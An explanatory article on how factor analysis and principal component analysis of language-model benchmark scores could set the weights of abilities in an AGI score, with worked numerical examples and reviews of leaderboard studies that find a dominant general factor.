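# Deriving capability weights from factor analyses of language model benchmark results

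## What factor analysis does and why an AGI score needs weights

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a person's, but people disagree about what exactly would count. One way to make the term more precise is to test a system on a list of abilities and combine the results into a single number, an AGI score. That score depends on how well the system did and on the weight of each ability, meaning how much it counts towards the total. Factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence, is one way to work out these weights.

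The choice of weights matters because current systems are very uneven. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten abilities taken from a taxonomy of human abilities and worth ten points each. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it in a later session. Its total was 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and describe them as "one of many possible configurations".

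Other weightings give quite different totals. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count for 20% each and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40%, GPT-5 scores 74%. The same answers score 44% if the three memory abilities (working memory, storage and retrieval) get the 20% weights instead.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on processing speed gets nine points out of a hundred for it even if it retains nothing between sessions, and Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no memory storage could reach a total score of 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

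The rule for combining the weighted scores matters too. On long-term memory retrieval, GPT-5 scores 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives several ways to combine the two scores. A plain average gives 33.5, and a 60:40 weighting in favour of fluency gives 40.2. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores so that one very low score sharply lowers the result, gives 0.1. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that in definitions of this kind, the list of abilities comes from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise, but they can still choose the weights and the combining rule.

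Two sources of weights could narrow that discretion. Machine-derived weights come from collecting many AI models' results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and calculating which abilities account for most of the variation among the models. Human-derived weights come from a taxonomy of human abilities based on research on people. The equal weights of Hendrycks and colleagues are human-derived, since the taxonomy determines which abilities each get a tenth of the total. Both kinds go back to factor analysis, applied to AI models or to people.

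### The score matrix and the positive manifold

Factor analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In research on people, each row is a person and each column is a test, but the arithmetic is the same.

Benchmarks have different scales, so the analyst first standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If models average 60 on a mathematics benchmark with a standard deviation of 10, a model that scored 75 gets a standardised score of 1.5. Every standardised column has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. A column in which every model has the same score has zero variance, so it can't be standardised. This affects the memory example, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on every memory storage subtest in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. A table containing only such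 models could not give memory storage any weight, however much it matters.

The correlation between two columns is the average product of their standardised scores. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other. If every pair of benchmarks in the table correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), described this pattern in the marks of English schoolboys. At a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow, he took the examination order in four subjects, adjusted it for age, and added two measures that nobody would have called academic: how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and a ranking of the boys' musical talent. The correlations he observed were these:

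| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. They also fall or stay the same as you move right or down the table, with one exception in the mathematics row. Spearman took this pattern as a sign that the subjects all depend on one common factor to different degrees, Classics the most and music the least. He described them as "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function".

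His evidence was thin by modern standards. The pitch figures came from 22 boys who took music lessons, and all his experiments together covered 123 people. When he corrected for measurement error, two of the resulting correlations were 1.01 and 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged them with lower values from a second formula to get 1.00. He said the principle needed much more evidence before anyone could accept it.

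Spearman also had to account for outside variables, which can produce or hide a correlation between two tests in any analysis of this kind. Among 36 village children, those with a sharper ear for pitch seemed less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.25. After he corrected for age and measurement error, the correlation became +0.41. The sample was so small that, by his own estimate, chance alone would produce the original figure about one time in three. Neither number deserves much trust, but the change of sign shows how much a background variable can affect a correlation.

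### The common-factor model

Spearman's idea fits in one line. For standardised scores on a given test,

score = loading × factor + specific part

The factor is an unobserved variable with one value for each individual, whether a person or a model. Each test has a loading that is the same for every individual. The specific part is everything the test does not share with the other tests, including error. With several factors, the right-hand side has one loading-times-factor term for each.

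A loading is the correlation between a test and the factor. Jensen (1984), in *General Intelligence Factor*, explains it as the test's correlation with a hypothetical test that measured only the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that comes from the factor. Spearman put the loading of mathematics at 0.86, so 74% of its variance is common (from the factor) and 26% is specific to mathematics. The split is 49% common and 51% specific for music, which has a loading of 0.70, and 19% common and 81% specific for the ability to tell two weights apart, which has a loading of 0.44.

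If tests share only one factor, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings. For example, three invented tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 would have correlations of 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. In practice, an analyst starts with the correlations and looks for loadings that reproduce them. Each test contributes a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. The squared loadings add up to 1.81, so the factor accounts for about 60% of the total, which is the common variance of the three tests.

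Principal component analysis looks similar to factor analysis and often serves the same purpose, but it doesn't separate out a specific part for each test. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores, chosen to capture as much of their total variance as possible, whether the tests share that variance or not. On the same three tests, the first component captures 2.17 of the 3 units of variance, or 72%, and the tests' correlations with it are 0.90, 0.87 and 0.77. The weakest test's correlation is 0.77, up from a loading of 0.6 in the factor model, because the component absorbs part of the variance specific to that test. Weights based on these correlations would give the third test noticeably more than weights based on the factor model.

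Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, emphasizes that factor models allow for measurement error, while principal component analysis explains all the variance in a "greedy" fashion. The choice of method seems to matter less for general ability in people, where, according to Jensen, the first principal component and the general factor usually differ only slightly.

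### Rotation and the number of factors

With more than one factor, the loadings are not unique. Suppose a battery has two arithmetic tests and two vocabulary tests. The first factor loads 0.7 on all four, and the second loads +0.5 on arithmetic and −0.5 on vocabulary. These can be interpreted as general ability and a leaning towards numbers or words. The analyst can also rotate the factors, replacing them with new mixtures of the same two that reproduce the correlations equally well.

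An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. After a 45-degree rotation in the example, each arithmetic test loads 0.85 on one factor and 0.14 on the other, and the vocabulary tests show the reverse. No general factor remains, and the largest factor's share of the variance has dropped from 49% to 37%, although the data are the same. Varimax, a common orthogonal method, is designed to give each factor a few large loadings and many small ones.

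An oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. In the example, each test loads 0.86 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.32. That correlation now reflects what had been a general factor. The analyst can recover a second-order general factor by factor-analyzing the correlation between the two factors.

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone used rotated factors and found separate abilities, such as number, verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation, but no sign of Spearman's general factor. Jensen calls this disappearance a mathematical artefact of the method, and adds that Thurstone himself eventually showed that the general factor returns when the rotated factors are allowed to correlate. Varimax and similar rotations hide a general factor by construction, so a study that applies varimax and reports several abilities of similar size has not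 shown that no general factor exists.

All of this is exploratory factor analysis, in which every test may load on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst first specifies a structure, for instance that the vocabulary tests have a loading of exactly zero on the arithmetic factor, and then checks how well the restricted model reproduces the correlations. To test whether a battery measures the same thing in two populations, the analyst forces the loadings to be equal in both and checks whether the fit gets worse. Wilson (2023) points out that exploratory analysis offers no such test.

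Exploratory analysis also leaves open how many factors to keep, so analysts use a retention rule. Under the Kaiser rule, they keep every component whose eigenvalue (the amount of variance it captures) is greater than 1, the variance of a single standardised test. In the three-test example the eigenvalues are 2.17, 0.56 and 0.28, so they keep one component.

The Kaiser rule tends to keep too many components, because even random numbers produce some eigenvalues above 1 when the table is small. Parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many random tables of the same size and keeping only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than those of the matching random components. If the second component has an eigenvalue of 1.3 in the real table and an average of 1.6 in the random tables, parallel analysis would drop a component that the Kaiser rule would keep. This choice affects machine-derived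 weights because an extra factor can add an extra ability to the AGI score, with its own share of the total.

### How much a general factor explains in people

A general factor is a single factor on which all the tests in a battery load positively. Researchers who study human intelligence call it g, after Spearman's notation, and more than a century of data supports it as a statistical regularity. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the largest check, in which the psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, some of them by researchers who had denied finding a general factor. In every study, the tests correlated positively and a general component accounted for around 40% of people's differences in performance, sometimes more.

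Other summaries give similar figures. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human cognitive tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts that share at 40 to 60%. In *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, Warne and Burningham analyzed 97 samples totaling 52,340 people. The first factor explained 45.9% of the variance on average. Only one factor emerged in 71 of the samples, and in 23 of the other 26, the multiple factors yielded a single second-order factor.

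Machine results should therefore be compared with the human figure of 40 to 50%, which leaves half or more of the variance to narrower abilities, single tests and error. This figure doesn't show what g is. Most psychometric models treat g as a cause of the scores, but one can equally treat it as a summary derived from them, and Deary and colleagues say that what produces the correlations is still a mystery. Whatever g is, there is a practical argument for taking loadings seriously. According to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, Jensen found that the subtests of a standard adult intelligence scale with larger loadings on g were generally better predictors of school grades and class rank.

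The figure also depends on the choice of tests. In the non-Western data, it averaged 45.9% with a standard deviation of 12.9 points, and the strongest first factor reached 86.3%. In his notes on the annotation site Hypothes.is, Warne suspects that the 86.3% arose because the battery had only four tests, three of them verbal, which correlated with one another at 0.72 or more. By contrast, *g versus c* reports that real correlation tables for intelligence tests often contain some low, zero or negative entries.

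The number of tests affects the share of variance that the first principal component captures, even when the tests are all equally correlated. If twelve tests all correlate at 0.45, the first component captures 50% of the variance, while with four such tests it captures 59%. The common factor accounts for 45% in both cases. Comparing a percentage for language models with the human 40 to 50% therefore requires knowing how many benchmarks were included, how similar they were, and whether the analyst extracted a factor or a component.

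## How a table of benchmark scores becomes a set of weights

The weights also depend, often heavily, on the number of benchmarks, how similar they are, and whether the analyst uses a factor or a component. Suppose two tests measure reasoning and correlate at 0.8 with each other, and a third measures memory and correlates at 0.2 with each of them. Memory can get from 3% to 36% of the total weight, depending on how the analyst turns those correlations into weights.

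### From scores to correlations

Real score matrices are missing many scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 language models on 14 benchmarks, and only 42% of the cells are filled. Some old benchmarks have no results for recent models, and the new benchmarks didn't exist when the old models came out. An analyst can drop every model with a missing score, which left Krakauer with 19 models for a set of five benchmarks. Calculating each correlation from all the models that have both scores keeps more data, but then two correlations in the same table may come from quite different groups of models. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, instead estimates each missing score from its five nearest neighbours in the data.

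The scale used for the scores matters as well. Going from 94% to 99% and going from 50% to 55% are both gains of five points, but the first removes five-sixths of a model's errors and the second removes a tenth. Epoch AI uses the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which makes the first gain about nine times as large as the second. Kearns uses a similar transformation that also accounts for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

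The analyst then standardises the columns and correlates them. The resulting weights therefore apply to standardised scores, whereas an AGI score usually adds up percentages. Suppose two benchmarks get equal weights, and the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points on one and 25 on the other. To give the benchmarks equal influence when adding percentages, the analyst has to divide each weight by its benchmark's standard deviation and rescale the results to sum to 100%, which gives 71% to the first benchmark and 29% to the second. If the analyst averages the raw percentages instead, the second benchmark will have two and a half times as much influence on the differences between models.

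### Extracting the first component

The weights of the first principal component satisfy one equation:

correlation table × weights = λ × weights

Here λ is the component's eigenvalue. Each test's weight is proportional to the sum of its correlations with all the tests, itself included, after each correlation is multiplied by the corresponding test's weight. So a test gets a large weight if it correlates strongly with tests that have large weights.

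Each test's weight depends on the other tests' weights, so the weights are found by repetition. The calculation starts with equal weights and adds up each row of the correlation table. Each reasoning test gets 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, and the memory test gets 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, so memory's share of the total falls from 33% to 26%. The next round uses 2.0, 2.0 and 1.4 as the weights, multiplying each correlation by its test's weight before adding up the rows. Memory's share falls to 22%, then to 20% and 19% in later rounds, and settles at 18%, with 41% for each reasoning test. The component's eigenvalue is 1.89, so it captures 63% of the total variance of 3.

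Software prints these weights as an eigenvector, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1 (0.67, 0.67 and 0.30), or as the correlations between the tests and the component (0.93, 0.93 and 0.42). Dividing either set by its sum gives the same 41%, 41% and 18%. Squaring the numbers first lowers memory's weight to 9%, so a paper that reports "weights based on loadings" needs to state whether it squared the loadings.

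Krakauer uses the eigenvector's entries directly as weights. A model's general score is the sum of its standardised scores, each multiplied by the entry for that benchmark. On the five-benchmark battery the entries ranged from 0.44 to 0.46, which is almost exactly equal weighting, since five identical entries would each be 0.45. The weights come out nearly equal whenever the benchmarks all correlate with one another to about the same degree. The twelve largest weights that Epoch AI published are less even but still close together, from 0.19 to 0.30.

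The weights also depend on which models are in the table. When Krakauer added models in order of release, adding DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. (Krakauer calls this "rotation", but it is unrelated to rotating factors to make them easier to interpret.) If five benchmarks started with equal weights, a turn of that size could raise one benchmark's weight from 20% to at most about 24%.

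### Three kinds of weights from the same table

Weights taken from the first component give memory 18%. Kearns points out that a component has no separate term for error, so a quirk in one benchmark's answer format counts as ability.

Factor-score weights come from a factor model and are used to estimate each language model's position on the unobserved factor. In the example, loadings of 0.89 for each reasoning test and 0.22 for memory reproduce all three correlations, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8 and 0.89 × 0.22 is about 0.2. In the standard regression method with one factor, each test's weight is proportional to its loading divided by its specific variance. This is 0.89 / 0.20, or about 4.5, for each reasoning test and 0.22 / 0.95, or about 0.24, for memory. Memory therefore gets only 2.6% of the total weight, because 95% of the variance in the memory test is unrelated to the factor.

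Factor-share weighting assigns weights to whole factors instead of single tests. The analyst keeps several components, rotates them, and weights each by its share of the variance they jointly capture. *Weights*, a chapter from an online guide to constructing indices, recommends this type of method because it reduces the risk of subjective bias from expert judgement. The Kaiser rule would discard the second component in the example, which has an eigenvalue of 0.91, but an analyst who wants to cover 90% of the variance would keep it, because the first two components together cover 93%. After a varimax rotation, the reasoning tests load 0.94 on one factor and 0.11 on the other, and memory loads 0.10 and 0.99. The two factors capture 1.79 and 1.01 units of variance, so the reasoning factor gets 64% of the weight and the memory factor 36%.

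A model that scores one standard deviation above average on both reasoning tests and two standard deviations below average on memory gets a total of 0.45 with the first-component weights and 0.92 with the factor-score weights. With the factor-share weights, its total is −0.08, slightly below average, if the reasoning score is the plain average of the two tests.

The gap between 2.6% and 36% comes from the choice of weighting method, not from a calculation error. Factor-score weights are meant for estimating what the tests have in common, and memory has little in common with the rest. Factor-share weights are closer to the division among abilities that an AGI score needs, but they depend on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. The Kaiser rule would have dropped the memory factor.

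### Adding more tests of the same ability

Suppose someone adds two more reasoning tests to the table. They correlate at 0.8 with each other and with the first two, and at 0.2 with memory. The models' scores on the memory test and its correlations with the original tests stay the same, but its first-component weight drops from 18% to 7.5%.

| Weighting method | Memory's weight with two reasoning tests | Memory's weight with four reasoning tests |
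|---|---|---|
| Equal weights for every test | 33% | 20% |
| First component | 18% | 7.5% |
| Factor scores | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Share of variance after varimax | 36% | 24% |

Part of the drop is crowding, which affects equal weights too. But the component also moves towards the larger cluster. Memory has 45% of the weight of a single reasoning test when there are two of them, and 32% when there are four. With crowding alone, memory would have ended up with about 10% of the total weight. The component's share of the total variance also rises from 63% to 69%, so the general dimension looks stronger although the models are the same.

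Duplicating the memory test has the opposite effect. If the table has two reasoning tests and two memory tests, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between pairs, each test gets 25% of the weight, so memory gets half. The weight of an ability therefore depends heavily on how many tests of it people happened to write and run. Krakauer's five-benchmark battery has two mathematics tests, one test each of general knowledge, coding and science, and no test of memory storage.

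One remedy is to average the reasoning tests into a single column before the analysis, so that duplicates no longer add extra weight. This leaves two columns, reasoning and memory. The first component weights any two positively correlated columns equally, so memory now gets 50% however strong the correlation is. Someone must also decide which tests measure the same ability, which is the kind of judgement that machine-derived weights were supposed to replace.

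### Tests on which every model scores zero

None of these methods gives any weight to an ability that no model has. If every model in the table scores zero on memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the analyst can't standardise that column, and statistical software will usually return an error or leave the column out.

Using covariances, which are average products of deviations without the division by standard deviations, avoids the error, but the storage test still gets a weight of zero. Its covariance with every test, including itself, is zero, so its line in the component equation is 0 = λ × weight. Since λ is greater than zero, the weight must be zero. A factor model also gives the test a loading of zero, because a loading describes how much of a test's variance comes from a factor, and this test has no variance. The result would be the same if every model scored 100%. Krakauer uses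 the standard deviation of scores among models released at around the same time to measure how well a benchmark separates models, and notes that a benchmark is useless for factor analysis once its scores cluster near the maximum.

When the first model acquires the ability, that model's results alone determine whether long-term memory is treated as part of general ability, and therefore how much it counts. Suppose one of twenty models scores 100% on storage and the other nineteen still score zero. The column now has variance, so it can have a weight. Its correlation with any other test is 0.23 times that one model's standardised score on the other test. If the model is two standard deviations above average at reasoning, storage correlates with reasoning at 0.46. If it is average at reasoning, the correlation is zero, and if it is one standard deviation below average, the correlation is −0.23.

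### When the choice of weights makes little difference

The choice of weights matters less when the tests correlate strongly with one another. For example, if every pair among four standardized tests correlates at 0.8, an equal-weight total has a variance of 13.6, and a total weighted 4:3:2:1 has a variance of 86. The covariance of the two totals is 34, so they correlate at 34 / √(13.6 × 86), or 0.994, and rank models in almost the same order.

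Wilks (1938), in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables*, proved that, under common conditions, almost any two weighted totals of the same variables correlate highly. He was dealing with the case in which there is no outcome to predict. Anyone building an AGI score is in the same position, because nobody has an independent measurement of general intelligence in machines to check the total against. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes that when people pick from the top of a list, the order stays nearly constant whatever the weights.

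Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, extended the argument to prediction and claimed that equal weights lose very little accuracy compared with the best possible weights, as long as the predictors all point in the right direction and correlate positively. He advised standardising the variables and adding them up. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, showed that Wainer's assumptions cannot hold with more than three predictors, though he agreed that equal weights are often nearly optimal.

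In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes described trying to predict later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students from their test scores, grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Predictions using regression weights correlated at 0.38 with the ratings when he checked them on fresh data, while predictions using equal weights correlated at 0.48. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes said they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor. Krakauer's battery has 19 models for five benchmarks, or fewer than four models per benchmark. Dawes's rule doesn't apply directly to component weights, which aren't regression weights, but it is a reason not to read much into the difference between 0.44 and 0.46.

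Rozeboom also worked out when the insensitivity fails. The squared correlation between a weighted total and an equal-weight total is, on average, roughly

1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

where v is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and α is a measure of the tests' consistency that rises with their number and their average correlation. For the 4:3:2:1 example, v² is 0.2 and α is 0.94. The formula gives 0.988, the square of 0.994. If the four tests didn't correlate at all, α would be zero and the correlation between the two totals would fall to 0.91. With only two uncorrelated tests, X and Y, Dawes gives a correlation of 0.80 between X + 2Y and 2X + Y.

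An average can hide bad cases, and Rozeboom showed that the worst case depends on the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first. For four tests that all correlate at 0.8, the ratio is 0.06, so the choice of positive weights can't change the total much. For the two reasoning tests and the memory test, it is 0.48. The factor-score total and the factor-share total in that example correlate at 0.90, so 19% of the variance in each is unexplained by the other. The models that move most between the two rankings have strong reasoning and weak memory, or the reverse.

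Even a correlation of 0.99 preserves only the ranking. Dawes defended correlation as the right measure because most decisions are comparative. A university, for example, wants the best applicants, whatever their absolute scores. But a definition of AGI usually involves a threshold, so absolute scores matter. A model that scores 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% on four tests has an average of 67.5%. Weighting the tests 4:3:2:1 raises its total to 76%, and weighting them 1:2:3:4 lowers it to 59%. If the threshold were 70%, the model would qualify only under the 4:3:2:1 weighting.

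## Leaderboard studies that find one dominant factor

When benchmarks correlate strongly, most sets of positive weights rank models in nearly the same order. Public leaderboards list many models' scores on the same tests, so researchers can use them to measure these correlations. Four analyses of benchmark results from 2023 to 2026 found that a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models. Published figures for its strength range from 66% to 99.8%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers calculated them.

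### The 2023 preprint

The earliest of the four is the first version of a study by Ilić and Gignac, which Ilić posted as a preprint in October 2023. He analyzed the results of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on Hugging Face. After he dropped some subtests, the rest had an average correlation of 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85.4% of the total variance. He also found one dominant factor in the results of 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tasks.

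The 85.4% figure adds little information beyond the average correlation, since the first principal component of twelve tests that all correlated at 0.84 would capture 85% of the variance. Parallel analysis also suggested two factors, although Ilić settled on one. A bigger problem is that he didn't filter the models, and many models on an open leaderboard are closely related.

### Near-duplicate models

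Anyone can download an open model, train it a little further or merge it with another, and upload the result under a new name. Popular models therefore have many near-copies on the leaderboard, and a factor analysis treats each copy as a separate observation.

Suppose 100 different models have uncorrelated scores on two tests. One of them is two standard deviations above average on both, and people upload 20 near-copies of it. The correlation across all 120 entries is then 0.40. If that model were instead two standard deviations above average on one test and two below on the other, the correlation would be −0.40. Near-copies also make the sample look larger than it is, so margins of error come out too small.

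In the 2024 version of the study, Ilić and Gignac tried to remove these copies. They downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face in March 2024 and used a clustering algorithm to group near-identical ones, which left 2,680. Three months later, 264 of those had disappeared from the site and two others had names that differed only in capitalization, which reduced the total to 2,415.

They then tried two ways of cutting the list of 2,415 models further. In the first, they judged by names and parameter counts (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training), removing 816 models and keeping 1,599. In the second, they applied a mechanical rule to the same 2,415, counting two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names were 20 or fewer single-character edits apart. This left 591 models. All three samples gave very similar results, so the main paper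 covers only the 591.

That agreement is reassuring, but all three samples had already been through the clustering step, so it can't show how much the closest copies would have changed the results. The name rule is also crude. Any two names of up to 20 characters are within 20 edits of each other, so the rule would treat unrelated models with short names and equal parameter counts as duplicates. It would also miss a near-copy with a long new name.

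### Twelve tests in four human categories

Ilić and Gignac asked whether language models' abilities are organised like people's. They assigned twelve tests in advance to four categories from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchical taxonomy of human abilities based on a century of factor analyses. Nine of the twelve tests came from one large multiple-choice exam, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU).

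| CHC category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | MMLU elementary mathematics (reasoning questions); GSM8K, a set of school word problems; HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three other sets of MMLU mathematics questions, one of them on algebra, statistics and econometrics |
| Domain knowledge | Three MMLU composites: law and ethics, health, miscellaneous |
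| Reading and writing | MMLU European history; MMLU US history; WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence |

All 66 pairs of tests correlated positively. The average was 0.73, and the range was 0.35 to 0.99.

The planned confirmatory model had a general factor at the top, four category factors below it, and the tests at the bottom. It failed because the estimation gave two of the category factors a negative leftover variance, which is impossible. A possible reason is that HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was supposed to measure reading. The lowest correlation in the table was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions from the same exam, which the researchers had put in different categories.

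They then explored the data without the four categories. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model reproduced the correlations poorly. It scored 0.814 on the Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit, below the minimum of 0.95 they wanted. A two-factor model scored 0.870 and looked unstable.

They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads directly on the general factor and a separate, narrower factor accounts for what the knowledge and reading/writing tests share beyond it. They also allowed three pairs of tests to share variance outside both factors: HellaSwag with WinoGrande, the two history tests, and two of the mathematics sets. The fit index rose to 0.977.

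In this model, the loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and averaged 0.81. Their squares average 0.656, so the general factor accounts for 65.6% of the total variance. The loadings on the narrower factor averaged 0.50.

The set with algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest general loading, 0.96. Its reliability, the share of its variance that isn't measurement error, was 0.93. The general factor accounts for 92% of its variance (0.96 squared), so almost all of its reliable variance is shared with the rest of the battery.

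The final model is weaker evidence than a confirmatory model usually is, because the researchers built it after the planned one failed. They added the third pair of tests based on the software's diagnostics. The samples of 2,415 and 1,599 don't provide an independent check, since they overlap heavily with the sample of 591.

Knowledge may also merge with reading and writing ability in people. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two correlated at 0.91.

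### Ability or achievement

The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical for people. Ilić and Gignac give several possible reasons. Language models don't get tired or distracted, and half of the twelve tests have more than 500 questions, both of which reduce error in the scores. The median reliability was 0.97, against an average of 0.88 for the subtests of a standard adult intelligence scale. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the six tests with the fewest questions still had an average correlation of 0.63.

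The tests were also more alike than those in a test battery for humans. None of them measured spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and the researchers accept that this probably inflated the general factor somewhat. They point out that even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler intelligence scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

Larger models tended to have higher general scores. The correlation between parameter count and general score was 0.54 among 577 models with known parameter counts, excluding two very large outliers. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly beyond 30 billion. Parameter count had a correlation of only 0.11 with the knowledge and reading factor, and essentially no relationship remained beyond 45 billion parameters. The general factor may therefore partly reflect size, although a correlation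 of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance in general scores unexplained.

Ilić and Gignac chose to name the factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence". An intelligence test should present problems that are new to the test taker, and a language model may do well on a benchmark because its training covered similar material. Ilić and Gignac cite a proposal that the psychologist Douglas Detterman made after IBM's Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011. Detterman wanted experts on human intelligence to write a new battery of tests, which a computer would have to solve without being programmed specifically for them.

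Ilić and Gignac say modern language models partly meet that condition because developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks themselves. But the models still generalise inconsistently and make mistakes most people would avoid. The researchers conclude that it is unclear whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement. If it reflects achievement, weights based on it mostly describe what developers have trained their models to do, which can change from one generation to the next.

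### Adding tests from human neuropsychology

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with newer models and harder benchmarks. They took scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and used principal axis factoring, which extracts factors from the variance that tests share. Parallel analysis suggested one factor. It accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading of at least 0.768.

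They read this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. So they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models released in 2025. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a grid of patterns and works out the missing one. In a test of spatial working memory, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries to avoid needless searches. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning.

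The average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, so together the new tests seem to add little information. The image version of Raven's matrices, however, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. When the published scores are averaged across pattern types, Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, solved about 49% of the puzzles and GPT-5 about 28%. The average for people is 81%.

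Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that their tests measure abilities that the general factor misses, but ten models are too few to settle the question. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, but only six models had scores on both.

On the memory test, the researchers showed the models every previous move, because a language model has no record of earlier turns unless someone supplies it. Eleven human volunteers averaged 0.90 without this history and 0.98 with it, which suggests that remembering was the hard part for them. GPT-5 had the full history and still scored 0.63 on the hardest image version, but it scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, so its difficulty was in working with the images. The adapted test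 therefore provides little evidence about memory in language models, and the study doesn't fill the gap that the standard benchmarks leave in measuring memory storage.

### A check at the level of single questions

A total score on one benchmark can also hide several abilities. In the Stanford student project *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson looked for them in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. They ran 37 models on its 513 text-only multiple-choice questions and kept the 29 models with nearly complete answers. They also had to drop the 85 questions that no model answered correctly, so the remaining 428 exclude the hardest ones.

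The students fitted an item response model, which estimates each model's ability θ from its pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They converted each discrimination into a loading, a / √(1 + a²), and calculated omega, the share of the variance in a total score that comes from the general factor:

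omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of (1 − loading²)]

Omega was 0.998, which the students present as their main evidence for a single factor. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the item response model has only one ability and the formula for omega has no term for a second factor, so the calculation could not have detected one. The large number of questions also pushes omega towards 1. If all 428 had a loading of just 0.3, so that the factor explained 9% of the variance in each, omega would still be 0.977.

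The students' other checks found little evidence of separate abilities. The exam's eight subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the first three principal components of the answer patterns. After they subtracted the correlations that the general factor predicted, questions from the same subject were no more alike than questions from different subjects. But the predicted correlations were about 0.46 too high on average, which the students attribute to scoring answers only as right or wrong.

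Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that dropping models with missing answers removed a disproportionate number of reasoning-specialised models. Their results are a reason to doubt that the exam's subject scores measure separate abilities, but they don't rule out abilities that cut across subjects, such as recall and multi-step reasoning.

### Why the percentages don't compare

The same data can give quite different figures, so the 85% from 2023, the 66% from 2024 and the 75% from 2026 may not reflect a trend.

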